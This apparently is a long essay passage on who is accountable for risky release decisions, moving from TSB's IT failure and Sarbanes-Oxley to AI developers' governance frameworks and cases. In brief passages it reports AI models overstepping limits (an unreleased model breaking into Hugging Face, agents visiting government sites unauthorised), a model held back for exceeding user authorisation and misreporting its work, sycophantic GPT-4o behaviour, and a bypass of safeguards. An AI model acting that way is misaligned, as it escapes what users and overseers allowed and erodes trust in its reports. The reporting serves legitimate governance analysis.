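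The case shows why written responsibilities help a forum. The regulator could start with the man whose job was to supervise SABIS and compare the letter he received with the sentence he signed, rather than work out who, among dozens of people, had caused the failure. The case against him did not cover the undocumented decision about the data centres, which may have done more damage.

### Did the right person pay?

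Critics can fairly object that the only individual fined was neither the chief executive nor a director who had voted to proceed. Abarca was a senior executive who sat on the bank's executive committee and earned about £777,000 a year. But the board made the final decision, and the regulator criticised it for failing to challenge the timetable and the departures from the testing plan.

Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, reached a similar view. It concluded that the board should have challenged the executives more and that the head of technology had failed to alert management to problems (Williams, *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, 2019). TSB's chairman said the board disagreed with some of the findings. Paul Pester, chief executive at the time, replied that if the findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" by testing one data centre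 and the decision had been "kept from me and the rest of the TSB board" (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019).

Pester's account, if accurate, is a good answer to the charge that he ignored the data-centre problem. But he and the directors knew that the project was late and that TSB had abandoned some of its own safeguards, so his account is a weaker answer to the charge that they should have asked more questions. The regulators fined TSB for those failings. The Bank of England gives the two fines as £29.75 million and £18.9 million, and Sabadell's shareholders ultimately bore the cost.

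The regime may make this outcome more likely. A signed attestation from the responsible expert gives a chief executive evidence that she took reasonable steps. The commission wanted to stop bankers from hiding behind collective decisions, but attestations from below can protect the people at the top just as well. Before the regime existed, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending at the bank HBOS, was the only senior banker regulators had fined over its collapse, and the commission had objected to this.

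In 2018 regulators also fined a chief executive, Jes Staley of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Because he had done this himself, the case is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a chief executive who approves something that others have prepared.

On balance, I think the fine on Abarca was justified and incomplete.

The person who vouches for the evidence should answer for it. Otherwise, a manager who softens a summary at a place like Tarn faces no consequences. But the people who rely on his word should also have to show what they asked him.

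### Signing the accounts

After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company to certify its financial reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no serious falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

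The first prosecution of a chief executive under these rules failed. Five former finance chiefs of the hospital company HealthSouth pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud and testified against their former chief executive, Richard Scrushy. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The criminal offence depends on what the executive knew, so ignorance is a defence. The British test depends on what steps a manager took, so she has less to gain from staying ignorant.

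Evidence on whether certification changed anything is mixed. In 2002 regulators ordered several hundred large companies to certify their recent accounts by an August deadline. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors hardly reacted to whether a company had certified. Beverly Hirtle, who looked only at banks, found that share prices rose somewhat when chief executives signed, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. Neither study measured how carefully executives had read the accounts. Congress changed the rules on auditors and internal controls at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether certification caused later improvements in reporting.

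Many chief executives responded by asking their subordinates to sign certificates of their own. This can make them more careful, but it also creates a chain like the one at TSB, where each person signs because someone else already has.

### What a private AI company could copy

A developer can name its responsible managers without anyone's permission. Tarn could publish a statement making one person answerable for the completeness of the safety evidence and another for the release decision. The manager who wrote the two-page summary would then have to certify that it left out nothing important, and the executive would have to record what she had asked before relying on it. TSB's experience also suggests that an attestation should describe finished work instead of expectations, and that the documents behind it should go to the people who decide.

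Tarn could also publish its committee's vote and the question the members answered. Publishing the question matters because, as with aducanumab, a company might release a model for a reason its advisers never considered. Some test results would have to stay secret because they might help an attacker, but Tarn could safely publish a vote count of four to one.

The committee itself would be harder to copy. FDA advisers have careers elsewhere, so the three who resigned over aducanumab gave up a part-time role. A member of Tarn's committee who resigned in protest would probably lose her salary, and perhaps shares in the company. Outside members would be freer to object, though Tarn would still choose them.

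No company can appoint its own regulator. The PRA could demand TSB's letters and board papers and fine a man who had already left the bank. Some laws now put duties on AI developers, but a company's internal statement of responsibilities does not give an outsider either of those powers. Tarn's board could dismiss the executive or hire a law firm to investigate, as TSB's did, but it would be judging a release it had itself allowed to stand.

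Tarn also has no equivalent of the FDA's public record. The FDA must publish its scientific reviews within about a month of approving a new drug, together with any assessment by its leaders (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*). Anyone who doubted the aducanumab decision could read the agency statistician's objections. Unless Tarn chose to tell them, its customers would not learn that one committee member had wanted two more weeks.

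## What AI developers' rules say about who decides a release

Real developers publish more about their decisions than Tarn does. Several have written rules on who reviews a dangerous model, who may release it and who can overrule that person. These rules are good evidence of formal authority, but they can't establish whether an executive reads the test results or signs whatever her advisers give her, just as German army regulations couldn't have established how much Ludendorff decided for Hindenburg. They do settle some questions that a forum will ask after a disaster, such as whether the advisers could have blocked the release and who had chosen them.

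### OpenAI's chief executive decides

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, in a trial policy that AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises. The fullest account of how the group works is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. It is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. A release goes through these steps:

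1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It should cover how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and "any notable limitations with the information provided".
4. The SAG recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
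5. OpenAI Leadership decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

At Tarn, the warning on page 41 would naturally have gone in the Safeguards Report. It would then have reached the committee, but not necessarily the executive. The SAG must give OpenAI Leadership a recommendation, its rationale and "any applicable risks", but is not required to pass on the report.

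Appendix B of the framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as a single person, "the CEO or a person designated by them". That person is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". A forum would therefore have one accountable officer to question, but it might not know who that is, because the chief executive can designate somebody else and OpenAI has no duty to publish the name.

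Appendix B also lets leadership decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG is supposed to review every release the framework covers, but the chief executive doesn't have to wait for its answer, so its role is advice rather than required consultation. There is a sensible reason for this, since a committee that could block a decision by failing to meet might also hold up an urgent order to withdraw a model. But OpenAI could have avoided that problem by letting leadership act alone only to delay or withdraw a model.

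OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG, the group that advises it, for renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If the members disagree, the chair's view becomes the recommendation, however many of them oppose it. The other members can influence the result only by persuading the chair, so the earlier calculations about casting the deciding vote don't apply. A chief executive who disliked the chair's advice could give the post to someone else without dismissing anyone. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine fresh perspectives with continuity, and they may well do that too.

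Under the framework, the SAG should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. An adviser following this instruction will tend to look for a way to release the model. The resulting advice may be sound, but an executive who receives it should know that her advisers have already taken the drawbacks of delay into account, so that she doesn't count them twice.

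The SAG has more power earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If the SAG decides that an updated model falls outside the framework, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report about it.

### Can he release a model the SAG has found unsafe?

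OpenAI's framework is unclear about whether leadership can release a High model if the SAG finds its safeguards inadequate. Such a model "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. But leadership can reject the SAG's recommendations and accept any residual risk. If the chief executive released the model despite the SAG's finding, he could cite this authority, but critics could argue that he had broken the safeguard requirement. The board would have to decide who was right, probably after the release.

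Either way, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the SAG received and the SAG's "decision and reasoning". Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who saw that the SAG had recommended waiting could infer that leadership had overridden it, and could report a suspected breach of the policy. This gives OpenAI's staff some of the informal power that O'Kelly and Dubnick wanted to count as accountability.

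The public would learn less, because OpenAI does not promise to publish what the SAG recommended. For major releases, it promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, unlike a British minister who issues a direction, could therefore override the SAG and publish only his own reasons.

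He would have to be more open if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI may do this if the rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on the ground that the danger already exists. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions partly answer the objection to "it would have been released anyway", because they rule out acting on a guess about what a competitor will do.

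### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says it did so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and because Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The most concrete change was a technical one. OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing.

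No finished replacement seems to have appeared by December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Appendix B therefore seems to still be in force. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach in May, when it published a second document for regulators.

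OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a newer procedure in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The post adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. If "may" means that a release can now skip the SAG, this is weaker than the April 2025 rule, under which the SAG reviews each covered deployment. But the sentence covers all three stages, including research in closed environments, much of which the SAG never had to review. The SAG's role could therefore have grown as easily as shrunk, and only the rewritten framework can show which.

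The SAG will make a recommendation on the rewrite, which will then follow the same procedure as a release. The chief executive therefore decides whether to change the rules that limit him, though the board can reverse his decision.

### The board committee's veto

The body that can most clearly stop Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May of that year, Altman was one of its four directors, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. By September the company had turned it into an independent oversight committee with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists the members as Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it;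 Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

Appendix B, published seven months later, gives the SSC a more limited role. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and demand information, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

The SSC's powers are stated most strongly in conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI, which began as a charity, needed them not to oppose a reorganisation of its business in 2025. Their conditions, announced that October, kept the SSC as a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's,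 though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

So the SSC can veto a release, but a model goes out unless the committee acts in time. The attorneys general tried to make the committee less dependent on what the company's leadership tells it by giving its chair the right to see what the company's directors see. They could do less about independence, because nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect.

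The conditions are more durable than Appendix B because OpenAI made these commitments to two public officials and cannot change them simply by publishing a new version. At many companies, risk thresholds limit what managers may release. Under these conditions, the SSC can also use its judgement to stop the release of a model that satisfies every threshold.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written for regulators, assigns responsibility to companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes. For detail on release decisions, the section on responsibility refers readers back to Appendix B. The framework also covers smaller harms than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands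 of deaths. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI could therefore have to give regulators a written justification for a risk too small to count as severe under the older policy.

### Anthropic's two signatures and its Trust

For its first years, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required two executives to agree, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The policy created the post of RSO, who looks after the policy and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, the two executives together decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether it had them. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it, with the evidence and any feedback, with the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

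The two executives approved jointly, while the board and the Trust were only informed. The RSO therefore had more formal authority than anyone on OpenAI's SAG and could not claim to have only advised. However, a second signature is a weaker check when both signers are senior managers of the same company and want the same launch.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it three times in the next three months (Anthropic, 2026). The rewrite shifted the focus from single releases to Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess the risk from all its deployed models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the reports also give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models.

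In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi finds points in the new policy at which two top executives, the board and the Trust can each veto a major advance in capabilities. But he objects that the policy has "no pre-deployment gate", which he calls its most important omission. Both can be true if the approvals apply to judgements about broad levels of risk rather than to each model's release. When a new model appears, Anthropic compares it with the last report and describes what has changed. A model could then reach customers under a judgement approved months earlier, about weaker models. As thezvi points out, a report every three to six months is slow for a company that releases a model about every two months.

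TSB's directors similarly struggled to say which of their five steps was the decision to go live. A forum investigating an Anthropic release would want to know who decided that the latest report still covered the new model, since that person might have affected the outcome more than whoever approved the report.

Anthropic reviews models before its own staff use them, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on that process. The report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals. A human reviewer on the SAG can lose their post and a member of the Trust can lose their reputation, but nobody can hold Claude to account in Bovens's sense, so whoever relies on its review has to answer for anything it misses.

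Anthropic's policy requires the most approval when an executive's excuse for a release is weakest. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to a world where competitors have already released similar ones. GovAI reports that if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve it. OpenAI requires a public acknowledgement in roughly the same situation. Approval by other people seems the better safeguard because they can refuse. But a public acknowledgement would let a rival dispute the claim that its own model was just as dangerous, so a developer could sensibly require both.

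The Trust was designed to be independent of Anthropic's investors. Anthropic described its original form as five people with no financial stake in the company who could choose and remove a share of the board's directors, rising over time to a majority. The Trust used to have only a small direct role in safety decisions. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let it request an outside review of a Risk Report, required Anthropic to brief it regularly, and gave it the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. That power may matter more than the briefings, because Anthropic's managers can't appoint an agreeable outsider without the Trust's consent.

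thezvi's broader complaint is that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so that its promises come down to trust. Anthropic did drop its earlier commitment not to release models without adequate safeguards, unless it is ahead of its competitors. The flexibility also works in the other direction. Version 3.1 makes clear that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the essay in which he did so). An accountable officer with wide discretion can be more cautious than his rules, but his successor could use the same discretion to be less so.

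Anthropic has reported some failures to follow its own rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were small, though Anthropic alone assessed the added risk, which it judged minimal. Reporting them is still more reassuring than a policy under which nobody ever reports a breach.

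### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other developers reveal less about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds. The company makes such a model generally available only after the "appropriate" governance body has found the safety case adequate. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because the reviewing body can stop a release by withholding approval. But the company can choose which body is "appropriate", and earlier versions of the framework listed several internal councils as candidates.

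Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance, or to their delegates, who decide whether to release the model. These officers must also be satisfied that staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. Tarn's executive had no such written duty. The duty doesn't require Microsoft's officers to read the full report, but it would make it harder for them to claim afterwards that someone else was responsible for the quality of the evidence.

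Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, gives the choice to "a leadership team", which can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. British bankers used to avoid personal blame by pointing to this kind of collective decision. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 instead designates owners for particular risks, such as those from weapons and cyberattacks. An owner has to keep a risk down but might not have the power to stop a release that would raise it.

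The table compares the rules. For the last three companies it uses the 2025 documents.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Who appoints the advisers | Record of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse one | Chief executive or designee | SAG's reasoning on file; its advice need not be public |
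| Anthropic | Staff, through Risk Reports | Senior executives | Board and Trust, if the case rests on marginal risk | Company proposes outside reviewers; the Trust approves them | Risk Reports give reasons for going ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Authors of the safety case | "Appropriate" governance body | The same body, by withholding approval | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
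| Meta | Research, product and review teams | "A leadership team" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's rules look bad in some of these columns partly because the company has written them down. Its framework says that the chief executive chooses his advisers and can act without them. A company whose rules don't cover these points may have the same arrangement or a worse one.

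### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the paper that gave one developer 90% for its risk committee and 0% for naming risk owners, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries where mistakes can kill people. They fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria include a named owner for every key risk and a set procedure for go/no-go decisions.

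Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, so failure to adopt rivals' practices explains only part of the low scores. Some of the shortfall may reflect standards better suited to a nuclear plant than to a young technology, such as the demand for numerical limits on risks that few developers can yet estimate well.

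The method rewards clear statements, so a policy could score well for its go/no-go procedure by stating plainly that the chief executive decides alone, even though that may be a poor division of power. The scores are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic has replaced the document that the paper assessed and OpenAI has added one.

### What the law asks for

The most detailed legal text on who should be responsible is the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code asks signatories to allocate four jobs:

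- Oversight, to a committee of the board or an independent body.
- Ownership of the risks, to executives who run the main business, such as the head of research or of product.
- Support and monitoring, to at least one senior executive who does not run any of that business, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance that the arrangements work, to somebody such as the head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate.

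The reasoning for giving ownership to the head of product resembles the case for duty holders in the air force. The person whose work creates a risk is in the best position to reduce it and shouldn't be able to leave it to a safety department. There is a separate monitor because the head of product usually wants the launch and may be tempted to accept too much risk to get it.

OpenAI's document for regulators covers the first of these jobs by naming the Irish company's directors. It gives no name or title for the other three. But OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it keeps for European purposes, so the full version, which only regulators can see, may well name risk owners. Regulators could then question those people, but customers and victims would not know who they are.

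The White House accord of September 2026 asks for less detail and has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, as the Associated Press reported. OpenAI already had such a committee. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as tying this work to the accord. The organisations get at least some of the access that OpenAI's own researchers have, including to unfinished models, source code and the engineers themselves:

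- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of a particular kind.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire will study models while they are still training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

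With this access, an assessor could read the equivalent of page 41 before a manager summarised it, and could tell the public what it said. The published tasks don't include a right to approve or refuse a release. The assessors' role would be closer to that of the FDA statistician who criticised aducanumab than to that of the advisory committee that voted on it.

American state laws concentrate on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments rebuilt much of the act on the model of California's SB 53, which has no such requirement. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding on a release, but it doesn't prescribe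 who must decide. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect how other governments regulate AI.

SB 53 makes a large developer's voluntary rules legally binding once they are in its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework promised that no model would be released without the safety committee's consent, an executive who ignored the committee would expose the company to a fine. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, or to put their firmest promises in some other document.

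It isn't clear how far this applies to OpenAI. The company has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies SB 53, and that framework refers to Appendix B only for "additional detail" about release decisions. A court might treat Appendix B as part of the framework or as background. Even if Appendix B were fully enforceable, a chief executive who released a model without waiting for the SAG would probably not have violated it, because it allows him to do so.

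## How release decisions at AI developers were made in practice

If Altman ever released a model without waiting for the SAG, OpenAI would not have to tell outsiders. Outsiders know about particular releases mainly from a lawsuit, leaks to journalists and what the developers chose to publish. The lawsuit covers the oldest cases. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, former executives and directors described under oath how OpenAI had released its early models.

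### The joint safety board

Before the SAG existed, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2022 OpenAI also invited outsiders to test GPT-4 by trying to make it misbehave. One of them, Nathan Labenz, recalls in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he supported the launch because he expected the good to far outweigh the bad. But he also told OpenAI that it was nowhere near having the model under control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release unless safety work advanced. When he asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, OpenAI would not discuss it.

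An adviser who doesn't know the standard can't say whether a model meets it. OpenAI could also have truthfully reported that Labenz favoured the launch and left out everything else he had said. Labenz has said that he then took his concerns to one of OpenAI's directors, who had not tried GPT-4, and that the company dropped him from the project.

OpenAI's directors knew little about ChatGPT before the company released it in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she now works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, which may be why nobody thought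 the directors needed to hear about it.

That winter Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the safety board had approved only one of them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. Accounts of Altman's part in this differ. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that Microsoft ran the test and Altman failed to tell his directors. thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, which also draws on Hagey's reporting, says that Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead. If so, he took part in the release decision, which is more serious than failing to report a partner's breach. Microsoft first told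 the *New York Times* in 2024 that the tests had not used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had and said the safety board had approved them afterwards.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Hagey's account, as relayed by thezvi, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the joint safety board. The company's head lawyer denied saying so.

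Murati repeated the main point under oath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth when he said it, she answered "no". This is better evidence than an anonymous leak, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But Murati now runs a rival AI company, and she was testifying about what she believed. Her answer was also useful to Musk's lawyers, who cited her, Toner and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever when they cross-examined Altman about his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

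Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert. Schizer said that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra explains that he was assuming Musk's lawyer could prove those facts. The jury never had to decide whether the lawyer had proved them, because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

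thezvi is a harsh critic of Altman but thinks that skipping the review "was not crazy", and objects only to the alleged lie about the lawyers. That seems a sensible distinction, since reviewing every small update to a model would take up time that reviewers need for the dangerous ones. However, a safety board can only stop a release that somebody brings to it. The important choice about GPT-4 Turbo was whether it counted as a model that needed review, and whoever made that choice could make the board's opinion irrelevant. OpenAI's present framework gives the final say on this question to the SAG, which would have settled the argument in 2023.

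On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of them, Natasha McCauley, later testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Staff and investors revolted, and he returned within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board.

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety. thezvi agrees about the motive but thinks they were right to dismiss him. Their power to do so was of limited use because their main witness, Murati, wanted him to stay. She had supplied much of the evidence against him but feared that removing him would destroy the company, Khaleej Times reports.

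### GPT-4o and the testers who felt uneasy

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged users who were angry or impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and on 2 May published an unusually frank account of the decision to launch.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand had liked it. OpenAI did not measure flattery in any of the tests it used to decide whether a model could launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but, like Thiokol's engineers on the night before Challenger's launch, could not put a number on their concern. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

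OpenAI says "we" throughout its account, so a reader can't tell who weighed the testers' unease against the other results, or whether that person had spoken to the testers. The company announced changes to its procedure but no penalty for anyone. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure. If it keeps this promise, a launch team will have to address a tester's sense that something is wrong, even if the model scores well.

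The SAG probably had no formal part in the decision, because the Preparedness Framework does not cover flattery. The mistake was also unusually easy to notice, because millions of people used the model and many of them complained in public within days. If a release helped a single attacker plan in secret, OpenAI might not find out for months, and testers who had been uneasy about the model might never learn that they were right.

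### Mythos goes to a few customers first

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model in February 2026 but did not make models of that class generally available until June. Until then it offered them only to selected partners, so that companies could secure their systems before attackers had similar tools. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the delay in a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which thezvi published in full. Amodei wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone, and that Anthropic had probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months.

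Amodei was listing things his company had done for safety at its own expense, so he had an incentive to describe the delay favourably. thezvi accepts that the items on the list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act. Amodei says "we" when describing the decision, and doesn't mention in his reply what the company's safety staff recommended.

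The case does show that a developer has options other than releasing a model or withholding it. Tarn's executive could similarly have offered her model to a few vaccine laboratories while her team finished testing.

The delay ended once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, somebody apparently bypassed them shortly after the general release. The US government then cited its national security powers and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes the company's caution as justified and the events that followed as somewhat unclear.

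### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks under its rules. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

The rating affected who received which version of Astra, but did not keep it off the market. Under the framework, a Critical rating raises the standard that safeguards have to meet rather than ruling out release. Altman or his designee then had to accept the residual risk, and outsiders can't tell whether that person followed the SAG's advice, negotiated over it or overrode it.

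### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in the laboratory

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised or for how it reported its work to the user. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models. Jain said that a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to do something that nobody has allowed.

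Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither report names the person who decided. Altman might have accepted a recommendation from the SAG against release. Jain's staff might have found the problem and never put the model forward, so nobody senior had anything to refuse. Or Altman might have decided before anyone advised him. Jain could have issued the same statement in all three cases.

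The Preparedness Framework doesn't list exceeding instructions, the reason Jain gave, among the dangers it covers. OpenAI had good reason to worry about this, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and had visited government websites without authorisation. But the SAG's thresholds may have had little to do with the decision. If so, OpenAI held back a model because people judged that it should, even though they had no written rule to rely on. It had failed to hold back GPT-4o on that basis.

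The decision also suited Altman. He had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown two weeks earlier, OpenAI had just paused the training of its most advanced models, and the heads of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when its researchers are worried and its chief executive already favours caution, but it is much weaker evidence that the researchers could have stopped a launch he badly wanted.

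### Anthropic's pause

Amodei announced Anthropic's pause himself, in an essay published on 30 November. Eadicicco reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up systems that would make its models' weights harder to steal. Amodei wrote that the pause was a precaution and that no particular danger had prompted it.

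Anyone who wants to question the pause therefore knows to ask Amodei, but it is less clear who advised him. Eadicicco's report mentions no recommendation from Anthropic's safety staff, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he may have been following advice or using the wide discretion that the company's policy gives him. The report also gives no end date for the pause. Because the pause covers general release, Anthropic could apparently still offer a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos.

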